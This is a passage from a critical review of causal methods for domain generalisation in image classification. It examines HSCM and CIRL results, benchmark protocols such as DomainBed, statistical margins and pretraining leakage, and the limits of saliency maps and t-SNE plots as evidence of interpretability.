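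The results do not clearly support or contradict the idea that attention to shape explains HSCM's improvement. If it does, one might expect a clear gain on sketches, which have little colour or surface pattern. With three training domains and ResNet-18, HSCM beats META by only 0.02 points on sketches, compared with 1.91 on paintings. With one training domain, however, its largest gain over META (4.35 points) comes from training on sketches and testing on the other styles.

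The results on CIFAR-10-C are odd:

| Severity of corruption | ERM | META | HSCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 87.80% | 92.38% | 93.28% |
| 2 | 81.50% | 91.22% | 92.64% |
| 3 | 75.50% | 89.88% | 91.36% |
| 4 | 68.20% | 87.73% | 93.33% |
| 5 (worst) | 56.10% | 84.52% | 94.44% |

Every other method in the comparison loses accuracy as the corruption gets worse. HSCM loses accuracy up to level 3 but then improves, and it scores higher on the most damaged images than on the least damaged ones. Tao and colleagues do not explain this. The network may have adapted to strongly edited images in training, or there may be an error in the evaluation or the table. The cause matters because levels 4 and 5 account for four fifths of HSCM's average lead over META.

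HSCM and META also both train with Gaussian noise, which is one of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, although the benchmark's creators discourage this. In this respect, HSCM can be compared fairly with META but not with ERM.

### The ablation

Tao and colleagues added the parts of HSCM one at a time, training on one PACS domain and testing on the other three. Chen and colleagues had done the same for META:

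| Version | HSCM | META |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 54.97% | 54.97% |
| With edits | 61.98% | 67.32% |
| With edits and causal intervention | 68.29% | – |
| Full method | 71.78% | 69.86% |

According to this table, the edits add 7.01 points to HSCM, the causal intervention 6.31 and the changing set of edits 3.49. The paper's text instead gives the accuracy with edits alone as 71.17%, a number that is not in the table, and attributes the 61.98% to the causal intervention. Everything apart from the edits adds 9.80 points if the table is right but only 0.61 if the text is, so the reader cannot tell whether the causal part of the method matters a great deal or hardly at all.

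In META's results, the edits alone raised accuracy by 12.35 points, out of a total gain of 14.89, which suggests that they matter a lot. HSCM uses the same 16 edits, but its table shows a much smaller gain from them. Even with the causal intervention added, HSCM scores only 0.97 points higher than META's network with edits alone.

The table's last two columns are also swapped. The full method scores 66.90% under "Photo" and 61.00% under "Sketch", while the main results give 66.90% for training on sketches and 61.00% for training on photographs. The base row appears to be a copy of META's row with a typing error. The two rows differ only in the cartoon score, which is 67.74% instead of META's 67.64%, and the stated average of 54.97% is correct only with 67.64%. Elsewhere, the paper lists an accuracy of 490.40% for another method on Office-Home. Each error is minor, but together they make it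 harder to trust the unusual figures for CIFAR-10-C.

The base network is also a weak starting point. META's paper describes it as trained only with the classification loss on the source domain, which is what ERM does, yet both papers list ERM higher, at 60.70%, in their main comparison. HSCM gains 11.08 points over ERM, compared with 16.81 over the base network.

No row of the ablation table removes the colour, texture or shape branch, or gives all three branches the same ordinary photograph. The ablation therefore does not test whether it helps to separate the attributes, and this separation is HSCM's main difference from META.

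### The case for HSCM

The best evidence for HSCM is that it beats META on PACS, digits and CIFAR-10-C, the three benchmarks where Tao and colleagues compare the two. When both train on one domain, HSCM leads by 1.92 points on PACS and 2.50 on digits. The edits alone are unlikely to explain this lead, because both methods use the same edits and weight them in a similar way. If the rest of the training was the same, the lead must come from the separate attributes, the new classifier or the changing set of edits. HSCM also works with a single training domain, unlike penalties that compare domains. It keeps colour and texture information, so it can use it for classes that depend on it.

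Tao and colleagues argue that people recognise objects by combining colour, texture and shape, and that a network organised in the same way should transfer better and be easier to understand. This argument does not depend on the back-door formula or the theorems. A designer could defend the three branches as a useful guess about vision and test them by experiment. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the CIFAR-10-C evaluation and run the missing ablations.

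Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the predefined extractors may not capture the complexity of dynamic or abstract images, and that extreme changes of domain may require adversarial or self-supervised training. They also want to reduce the amount of computation. The first limit affects the causal model because its shape variable is whatever the shape extractor produces. If that output includes texture, or misses the outline of an abstract drawing, the arrow from shape to label no longer represents the effect of shape.

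## Whether causal methods are more accurate in new domains

The accuracy figures for CIRL and HSCM come from the teams that designed those methods. A fairer comparison requires one team to run every method with the same network, data and tuning effort.

### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduces DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets, and uses it to compare ERM with eight methods designed for domain generalisation. Only one of the eight, IRM, has a causal motivation. Most of the others match features across domains, mix images or give more weight to difficult domains.

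Every method had the same budget of 20 random settings for each test domain. The networks trained on 80% of the images in each training domain, and the remaining 20% served to choose among the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which took 45,900 networks. They also reported results with settings chosen on images from the test domain. The table compares ERM, IRM and CORAL, a method that matches the mean and covariance of the features:

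| Method | Settings chosen on | Colored MNIST | PACS | Office-Home | All seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Training domains | 52.0% | 85.7% | 67.5% | 67.0% |
| IRM | Training domains | 51.8% | 84.4% | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| CORAL | Training domains | 51.7% | 86.0% | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| ERM | Test domain | 58.5% | 87.1% | 67.1% | 68.9% |
| IRM | Test domain | 70.2% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 69.2% |
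| CORAL | Test domain | 57.6% | 86.9% | 68.6% | 69.1% |

When settings were chosen on the training domains, CORAL had the highest overall average accuracy, only 0.2 points above ERM. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, however the settings were chosen.

ERM's 85.7% on PACS also beat the best earlier result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found, 84.5%. They credit a larger network (ResNet-50), strong data augmentation and careful tuning, and add that other methods might gain from the same changes. Their result therefore does not refute earlier work. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) applies a similar protocol to multimodal data. It goes further and attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation.

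IRM's overall lead over ERM comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST. When the settings were chosen using the test domain, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points on Colored MNIST and by 0.3 points overall, but it averaged 1.8 points less than ERM on the other six datasets.

Choosing settings on the training domains puts IRM at a disadvantage on Colored MNIST, because a network that ignores colour scores lower in some of those domains. Choosing them this way is still a fair test of what a user can achieve without test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalisation method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

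### How large a lead has to be

Many published leads are below one point, so it matters how large a difference chance could produce. One source of chance is the selection of test images. The 9,991 images in PACS consist of 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. If a method classifies a proportion $p$ of a domain correctly, its accuracy on $n_d$ images has variance $p(1-p)/n_d$. Averaging over four domains gives each a weight of one quarter, and the difference between two independent averages has twice the variance of one. The standard error of the difference is therefore

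$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{16}\sum_{d=1}^{4}\frac{p(1-p)}{n_d}}$$

If accuracy is 87% in every domain, this is 0.5 percentage points. Two equally good methods would differ by more than about 1 point by chance in one comparison out of 20.

Both methods classify the same test images and often misclassify the same ones, but the formula assumes that each method has its own sample. Only images that one method gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in accuracy. If these make up a share $q$ of each domain, $q$ replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula, as long as the lead is small. If the methods' errors were independent, $q$ would be about 23%. The standard error falls to 0.3 points if $q$ is 8%, and to 0.2 if it is 4%. A paired test uses these disagreements, but it requires the predictions for each image, and published tables usually give only averages.

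Paired testing does not remove the variation that comes from retraining a method with different starting weights. In DomainBed, with settings chosen on the training domains, the standard error of a method's PACS average over three repeats ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points, and was 0.5 for ERM. If two methods each have a standard error of 0.5, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.7. With three runs per method, an ordinary t-test would then require a lead of about 2 points for significance. More runs would lower this threshold.

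More recent results vary by similar amounts. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists errors of 0.1 to 1.2 points for the PACS averages of ten methods, and up to 3.2 points on sketches alone. It reports 83.8% accuracy for ERM, almost 2 points below the DomainBed figure, and 81.1% for IRM.

Choosing the highest-scoring method from a long list also biases its measured accuracy upward. If nine methods had the same true accuracy and each measured average had a standard error of 0.5 points, the highest of the nine would exceed the true accuracy by about 0.7 points on average.

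By these standards, CIRL's 0.63-point lead over FACT and HSCM's leads of less than a point with three training domains are too small to establish an advantage, but CIRL's lead over pooled training is much too large to be due to chance. These calculations don't extend to a fifth domain, because the sample for that question is the four domains, not the 9,991 images.

### Whether the test domains are still unseen

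DomainBed's networks for photographs and drawings did not start from random weights. They had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and one of the PACS domains consists of photographs. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much this helps. They trained one set of ResNet-50 networks in full and another set only in the last layer, which leaves the features from ImageNet unchanged:

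| Test domain | Only the last layer trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, photographs | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| PACS, paintings | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 45.9% | 77.1% |
| Office-Home, average | 67.9% | 65.5% |

On photographs, learning new features from paintings, cartoons and sketches did not improve on the ImageNet features. The more a PACS domain differed from ImageNet, the more full training helped. On Office-Home, full training lowered average accuracy. High accuracy on these domains is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned something transferable from its training domains.

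Yu and colleagues call this a leak of information about the test data. The comparison does not show that the networks had seen the test images, and full training can also damage good features the network already had. But the ImageNet labels do seem to matter. When the starting network had learned from ImageNet images without labels, using the MoCo-v2 method, full training was clearly better on Office-Home (57.3% against 43.4%).

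Choosing settings on the test domain also leaks test information. On two groups of domains from the large datasets DomainNet and NICO++, it raised ERM-style scores from 39.9% to 40.8% and from 74.3% to 75.5%. Those gains are as large as many published improvements. They shrank by 35% and 42% when the same settings had to be used for three test domains.

Yu and colleagues then compared ten methods again, using networks pretrained without labels and testing each trained network on several domains where the data allowed it. ERM ranked sixth with ResNet-50 and fifth with a vision transformer. IRM ranked seventh both times, 0.2 points behind ERM, compared with 2.1 points behind on the old leaderboard. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the course of training and makes no causal assumption, came first on every leaderboard and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. These results show that a method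 can beat ERM in new domains under a common protocol, although IRM did not.

Larger pretrained models make it harder to find an unseen domain. Many recent methods start from CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions on hundreds of millions of examples from the web, where paintings, cartoons and sketches are common. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains within each standard benchmark are not well separated for such a model. It suggests that pretraining may have included the test data, and proposes a harder test that changes both the style of the images and the set of classes.

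Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked at individual test images. For each one, they searched 400 million web images for the most similar picture. This similarity predicted only weakly whether a fine-tuned model would classify the image correctly. A much better predictor was how well CLIP had matched the image to its correct label before fine-tuning:

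$$\mathrm{alignment}(I, T) = \frac{f_I(I) \cdot f_T(T)}{\lVert f_I(I)\rVert\, \lVert f_T(T)\rVert}$$

$I$ is the image, $T$ is a caption such as "a photo of a horse", and $f_I$ and $f_T$ turn them into vectors. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Teterwak and colleagues scored the images in five DomainBed datasets by how closely CLIP matched each one to its label, and split them at a score of 0.21. Above that score, recent methods did extremely well, sometimes better than a model trained on the test domain. Below it, every method did poorly, and a leading recent method was slightly worse than a combination of older ones. Much of the recent progress on these benchmarks therefore comes from images that CLIP already matched well to their labels.

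An image may score low because it is difficult or mislabelled, rather than because it is of an unfamiliar kind. Teterwak and colleagues discarded images scoring below 0.15 because so many were mislabelled, which removed as much as 12% of one dataset. Some labelling errors probably remain between 0.15 and 0.21. They also cite evidence that including test domains in the pretraining data substantially affects results, which is the subject of *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025).

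A causal method that starts from CLIP and scores well on PACS may owe its score to CLIP, which may already recognise test domains such as sketches. That saves users work, but to measure what the causal part adds, researchers would need to compare the same starting model with and without it, on images that the starting model handles badly.

### Causal features in tables of data

With images, a poor result can mean that the network failed to find the causal features. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) avoids this problem by using tabular data, where each feature has a name and people can judge whether it is a cause. Its 16 prediction tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each dataset has several domains.

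Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A larger set of "arguably causal" features also included those that might be causes, or that might both affect the label and be affected by it. They called the features that were clearly effects of the label "anti-causal".

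In the diabetes prediction task, for example, the domains are racial groups. Education and former smoking are causal features. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal, because diabetes makes it more likely. Of the 25 features, 4 are causal, 17 are at least arguably causal and 6 are anti-causal.

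Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of models on each set of features, tuned them on the training domains and tested them on new ones. In all 16 tasks, the models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy in the new domain, within the margin of error. The models trained on the arguably causal features came next, and those trained on the strictly causal features came last.

A model can be less accurate overall but lose less accuracy when the domain changes, so they also measured this drop in accuracy. In 7 tasks, it was significantly smaller with all the features than with the causal ones. It was smaller with the causal features in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

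Nastl and Hardt found that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned a cause in only one of the six tasks where they applied it.

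The strictly causal sets are often very small, which limits the comparison as a test of causality. In the hospital task, only 5 of the 7,491 features count as causal. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label. A model with so little information would probably do badly even if its features were perfectly stable. The arguably causal sets are a better test because they are larger, but models using them were also no more accurate than models using all the features.

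Nastl and Hardt also checked whether misclassified features could explain the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal sets and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost nothing beat the full set. The exception was a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain. This is odd, because the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

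They offer a simple explanation for the general pattern. If the domains differ only in how common each combination of feature values is, and the chance of each label given all the features stays the same, then the best classifier in one domain is also the best in every other, and removing features can only lose information.

### The reply: which features shifted

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that these results do not contradict causal theory, because the datasets do not meet its assumptions. They re-examined plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix for three datasets where the full feature set had the largest advantage. The plots show how much each feature's relation to the label changes between domains.

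Nastl and Hardt had classed many of the features that changed most as causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income data. Many non-causal features hardly changed, so a model with all the features could use stable information that the causal model lacked.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were wrongly classed as causes or that unmeasured confounders affected them. An omitted cause could have the same effect. In all these cases, the chosen features are not the complete set of direct causes that the theory requires. Nastl and Hardt agree that the assumptions probably fail in such data. They see this as the problem, because a user who selects causes with expert advice has no guarantee of a more robust model.

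Machlanski and colleagues also constructed data in which the causal predictor wins. Their equation is

$$y = a x + s\, b^\top r + N$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ holds the others, and $N$ is noise with variance 1. The training data have $s = 1$. With $s = 1$ at test, the model with all the features did better. With $s = -1$, which reverses the relation between $r$ and $y$, the causal model did better.

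A version with one feature $r$ shows how large the shift must be for the causal model to be more accurate. Let $a = b = 1$, and let $x$ and $r$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The model with both features learns to predict $x + r$ and has a squared error of $(s-1)^2 + 1$, while the causal model, which uses only $x$, has an error of $s^2 + 1$. Their errors are 1 and 2 respectively when $s = 1$, and 5 and 2 when $s = -1$. The causal model is better only when $s$ falls below 0.5, so a modest weakening of the unstable relation is not enough, as in the earlier linear example with a cause and an effect.

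If the equation describes how the data arise, $r$ is a cause of $y$, but its effect reverses. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of dropping features whose relation to the label is unstable, whether or not they cause it. Knowing which features are causes helps only if it also indicates which relations will change.

Nastl and Hardt say it is up to advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed. They mention image data as a promising case and cite *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024), which derives a penalty from independences in a causal graph. They single out its results on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap data, and Spurious PACS, a modified version of PACS.

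### Benchmarks where the correlation never reverses

If causal methods help mainly when a spurious correlation reverses or nearly disappears, a benchmark without such a change cannot show their advantage. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks lack such a change. Their evidence is that these benchmarks show "accuracy on the line", a pattern across many models in which those with higher accuracy in the training domains also tend to have higher accuracy in the test domain.

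The example with $x$ and $r$ shows why this pattern is a warning. Let a predictor output $x + wr$, where $w$, between 0 and 1, measures how much it relies on $r$. Its error is $(1-w)^2 + 1$ in training and $(s-w)^2 + 1$ at test. If $s = 0.9$, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.9 lowers both errors, even though $r$ is unstable. If $s = -1$, raising $w$ lowers the training error but raises the test error, so a method benefits from ignoring $r$ only in this second test domain.

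An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives theoretical support for this condition. A benchmark is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations reverse in the test domain or weaken enough relative to the noise. Such benchmarks do not show a strong positive relation between the two accuracies. For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

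Colored MNIST is the only DomainBed dataset with a deliberate correlation that reverses, as *Spawrious* (2023) points out, and its coloured digits are much simpler than photographs. *OoD Bench* (2022) similarly distinguishes diversity shift, where a new domain contains new kinds of images, from correlation shift, where the link between an attribute and the label changes. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's results fit this distinction, since their method beats ERM by a large margin on Colored MNIST but does not beat it on PACS.

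An average can also hide a reversal that affects only some images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of varied models per dataset and searched the test domain for images on which the better models in training did worse. The table shows the largest set they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower between the two accuracies:

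| Dataset | Images in the test domain | Largest set with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |
| Terra Incognita (one location) | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| VLCS (one photo collection) | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Chest X-rays (one hospital system) | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |

A search for negative correlations could find them by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images with one set of models and measured the correlation with another. Random sets of images still had a strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the selected images were not just the hardest ones. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images looked more like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

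PACS is the weakest test of the four, at least when sketches are the test domain. A model that improves on the training styles usually improves on sketches too, and relying on a misleading cue rarely causes it to misclassify a sketch. The gains of CIRL and HSCM on PACS may show that these methods handle new styles better, but the gains are poor evidence that the methods have stopped using spurious features. Chest X-rays would be a much more demanding test.

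Methods for domain generalisation do not reliably beat ERM even when a spurious correlation reverses at test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and flipped them at test. The methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they did much worse than ERM trained on data without the added correlation. They relied less on the correlation but did not recover most of the useful signal.

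### Causal knowledge with a few labelled examples

In many applications, the user can label a few examples from the new domain, which can help them decide which of several causal assumptions to trust. Kostin and colleagues study how much this helps in linear regression. Partial knowledge of the causal graph gives a list of feature sets that may be invariant. For each set, the user trains a candidate predictor on plentiful source data, then uses $n$ labelled target examples to choose among the $M$ candidates.

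Causal knowledge helps if the best candidate is good and its expected squared error in the target domain is lower than that of every other candidate by a margin $\Delta$ of at least roughly

$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log M}{n}$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. With 8 candidates, the threshold is about 0.04 for 50 labelled examples and about 0.004 for 500. The source data must also be large enough to train the candidates well, and the inputs must not change too much between domains.

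A short calculation shows where the $1/n$ comes from. Suppose the best candidate $h_*$ predicts the true average label and another candidate $h$ does not. On an example with label $y = h_* + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, their squared errors differ by

$$(y-h)^2 - (y-h_*)^2 = (h_*-h)^2 + 2\varepsilon(h_*-h)$$

The average of this difference is $\Delta$, and the noise term has variance $4\sigma^2\Delta$. Over $n$ examples, noise therefore shifts the measured difference by about $2\sigma\sqrt{\Delta/n}$, which is smaller than $\Delta$ when $\Delta$ exceeds $4\sigma^2/n$. The factor $\log M$ appears because a longer list has more candidates that could look good by luck.

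If no candidate is exactly right, picking the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples may require a margin of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.2 with 8 candidates and 50 examples. Kostin and colleagues reach the smaller threshold by combining predictors and eliminating candidates in several rounds.

Above the threshold, a good list of candidates can greatly reduce the number of target examples needed. Learning a linear rule with $d$ features to within an error of $\epsilon$ takes a number of examples proportional to $d/\epsilon$ from target data alone, but can take a number proportional to $d$ with the list. For 20 features and an error of 0.01, that is 20 examples instead of 2,000, again ignoring constants.

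Kostin and colleagues also prove that the threshold is necessary. If the margin is below it, no procedure can reliably match the better candidate to within less than $\Delta$, even with only two candidates and unlimited source data. They also show that large shifts in a linear structural causal model produce large margins, which fits the evidence from reversed correlations.

Their theorem does not cover networks that learn features from pixels. A user could still treat networks trained with different penalties as the candidates and compare them on a few labelled target images, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

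In the example with $x$ and $r$, the two models' errors differ by $|1 - 2s|$. If the correlation reverses completely, the margin is 3, and a few labelled examples should be enough to choose the causal model. If $s = 0.49$, the margin is 0.02 and about 35 examples are needed according to the formula, but choosing the wrong model then adds only 0.02 to an error of about 1.25.

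## What the interpretability evidence shows

A method like HSCM has separate branches for colour, texture and shape. Calling it interpretable involves four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The parts of the model have names | A description of the design |
| Each part encodes what its name says | Tests of what information each part carries when the attributes vary separately |
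| The prediction depends on the parts as stated | Changes to one part at a time, with the effect on the output |
| A person can use the explanation to predict the model | People's guesses about the output, with and without the explanation |

A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Let $s$ be 1 for an elephant's outline and −1 for a horse's, and let $t$ be 1 for elephant skin and −1 for a horse's coat. Suppose the branch labelled "shape" also encodes texture and outputs $s + 2t$. The classifier uses only this branch, and predicts "elephant" if the output is positive and "horse" if it is negative. An explanation that attributes the whole decision to the shape branch is then correct. But for an elephant's outline filled with a horse's coat, the output is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the classifier predicts "horse", while a person who trusted the branch's name would have expected "elephant".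 Conversely, a branch could encode only shape but be given no weight by the classifier.

### Pictures of the separated inputs

Tao and colleagues support HSCM's interpretability with three sets of pictures: the separated inputs, activation maps from inside the network, and plots of its final features. The inputs come from CIFAR-10, its corrupted version at severities 1, 4 and 5, and all four domains of PACS. As the corruption worsens, the colour images turn into noise and the texture images blur, while the shape images keep clear boundaries.

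Fixed extractors make these images before the classifier receives them, so the images would look the same if the classifier had random weights. They show how the designers built the input, which supports the claim that the parts have names. A reader can also check by eye whether a shape image still contains surface pattern, but this check is weak because networks can use traces that people miss. For example, the colour network in the Humanoid Vision Engine recognised far more classes from scrambled images than people did.

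Stable shape images could help explain why HSCM's accuracy holds up on corrupted images, but not why it rises at the two highest severities.

The sketches are more informative. Tao and colleagues report that a sketch's colour and texture images are black, while its shape image keeps the outline. If the black images are the same for every class, HSCM can only tell sketches apart by what the shape image contains. This is evidence that the prediction depends on the shape branch, but only for sketches, where any classifier has little to use besides lines.

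It is also surprising that the colour images HSCM makes from PACS sketches are black. A sketch is mostly white paper, and HSCM's formula keeps every amplitude, including the one that sets the average brightness, so the colour image should be bright. It could still come out black if the program removes the paper first, or if the new phases make the average negative and the display shows negative values as black.

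### Activation maps

Grad-CAM, which HSCM also uses to find the object in a photograph, is the best-known method for making activation maps. It works on the last convolutional layer, where each feature $m$ has an activity $A^m_{ij}$ at every position $(i,j)$ of a coarse grid. With $y^k$ for the score of class $k$ and $P$ for the number of positions, the map is

$$M_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m A^m_{ij}\Big), \qquad \alpha_m = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^k}{\partial A^m_{ij}}$$

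The weight $\alpha_m$ measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in feature $m$, and the map sums the weighted activations at each position. For ResNet-18 and a 224-pixel image, the map is a 7 × 7 grid.

The result is one number per position, which shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. A network that detects long necks and a network that detects brown patches would both produce a bright spot on a giraffe's neck. The position is also approximate, because each cell in the last layer depends on a large part of the image, so activity at the neck may include information about the grass.

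Tao and colleagues show a separate map for each of HSCM's branches. They consider the colour maps important for the dog, elephant and guitar, the texture maps for the horse and house, and the shape maps for the giraffe and person.

However, positions in the colour and texture inputs do not correspond to positions in the photograph, because phase scrambling moves every pattern to an arbitrary place and the texture image is four squares joined together. A bright spot in a map of either input therefore cannot mark a part of the animal. If the maps instead come from sending the ordinary photograph through each branch, they show how the branch responds to an input it does not receive when HSCM makes a prediction.

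Lv and colleagues use attention maps to argue that CIRL's features behave like causal factors. In their main example, a PACS painting of a giraffe, CIRL's map covers the long neck, while the baseline's map covers a texture that resembles a mane. The baseline misclassifies the picture.

The map is some evidence that CIRL does not recognise this giraffe by its savannah background. But it comes from a few chosen pictures, with no figure for how often the maps highlight the animal across the whole test set. The comparison is also between a correct answer from CIRL and a wrong one from the baseline. Maps of this kind depend on the class they explain, so if each map explains its own network's answer, the two maps would differ even if the networks had the same features. A mane is also good evidence for a horse, so the baseline may have misread a part of the animal rather than relied on a spurious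 background.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed, as a minimum standard, that a saliency map reflecting what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In another they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which are sharper, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

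HSCM's activation maps use a method related to Grad-CAM, so these results don't count against them. But HSCM's separated inputs would fail the first test by construction. Passing shows only that a map depends on the trained weights, not that a person can learn anything from it.

In two experiments, visual explanations gave people little or no help in working out what an image classifier would output. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps helped people notice some of the features a network responds to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), 150 crowd workers saw images that a classifier had mislabelled and tried to pick the wrong label it had chosen. Workers who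 also saw visual explanations were roughly 10% less accurate.

Not every result is negative. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested 1,150 people in three settings and found that the maps were much more useful in some settings than in others.

The evidence for HSCM and CIRL includes no experiment of this kind. HSCM may be harder to predict than its three named branches suggest, because its self-attention classifier computes new weights for every image. If shape had the most weight for one image of an elephant, a person can't assume it will have the same weight for the next.

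### Clusters and scores

The third set of pictures for HSCM consists of t-SNE plots. This technique places each image as a point on a page so that images with similar features end up close together. It turns the distances between features into neighbour probabilities $p_{ij}$, does the same for distances on the page to get $q_{ij}$, and moves the points to minimise

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

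In the plots for cartoons and sketches, META's classes overlap, while HSCM's form distinct groups. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to the way HSCM separates colour, texture and shape.

A t-SNE plot can't show such a separation. Its only input is the set of distances between feature vectors, and a rotation $Q$ leaves all of these unchanged:

$$\lVert Qz_i - Qz_j \rVert = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

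If one coordinate of $z$ held colour and another held shape, a rotation could mix them completely without changing the plot. Distinct groups show that the features separate the classes, which the accuracy figures already measure. If every class had its own colour, a network that used only colour would produce perfectly separated groups.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, use the technique for a question it suits better. Their network has separate branches for the object and the domain, which share only the first few blocks of layers. They plotted the object features for PACS with paintings as the unseen domain. Both ERM and a basic version of their method separated the seven classes. Images from different domains also formed visibly separate groups under ERM, but mixed under their method.

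This suggests that the object features carry less information about the domain, but a plot can hide any that remains. Suppose one feature is 0 for every photograph and 0.1 for every painting, while the others vary by 10 or more. The domains would look mixed in the plot, but a classifier using only that feature could identify the domain every time.

Lv and colleagues offer two numerical scores for CIRL. The first is meant to measure how independent its features are, using the matrix $C$ from its factorisation loss:

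$$\lVert C \rVert_F^2 - \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C) \rVert_2^2 = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

CIRL scores much better than the baseline, and its score improves during training. But this score is exactly twice the second term of CIRL's loss, so the result confirms that training reduced a quantity it was designed to reduce, which the baseline was not trained to reduce. Like the loss, the score measures correlation, not independence.

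The second score is meant to show how important each feature is to the classifier. Lv and colleagues calculate it from the classifier's weights, after rescaling each feature's weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. The score averages 3.22 for CIRL, 3.17 for MatchDG, 3.12 for FACT and 3.10 for the baseline. It also varies least across CIRL's features, with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the baseline.

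This rescaling removes the size of the differences between a feature's weights, which the score needs. With three classes, weights of 0, 5 and 10 and weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 both become 0, 0.5 and 1, although the second feature has almost no effect on the classifier's output. Deleting a feature and measuring the change in accuracy would test its importance more directly.

### Associations, interventions and counterfactuals

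Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give a general account of such mismatches. They write about language models, but their scheme applies to any network. It uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, in which evidence for one level does not justify a claim at a higher level. For an image classifier, the levels look like this:

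| Level | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Can an observer read an animal's outline from the "shape" features? | Features recorded on a set of images |
| Intervention | Does replacing the "shape" features change the output? | The network run with those features replaced and the rest left alone |
| Counterfactual | Would the network have recognised *this* giraffe without its patches? | A result for the same image, and a model of what else would have stayed the same |

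The t-SNE plots and CIRL's independence score are associational, because they describe the features without changing anything. Even a perfect readout of shape from the shape branch would be associational. It would not show that the network's output depends on shape, because a network can carry information that does not affect its output.

Activation maps are an intermediate case. Because they use derivatives, they can miss what happens when a whole cue disappears, as the Humanoid Vision Engine's contribution scores can.

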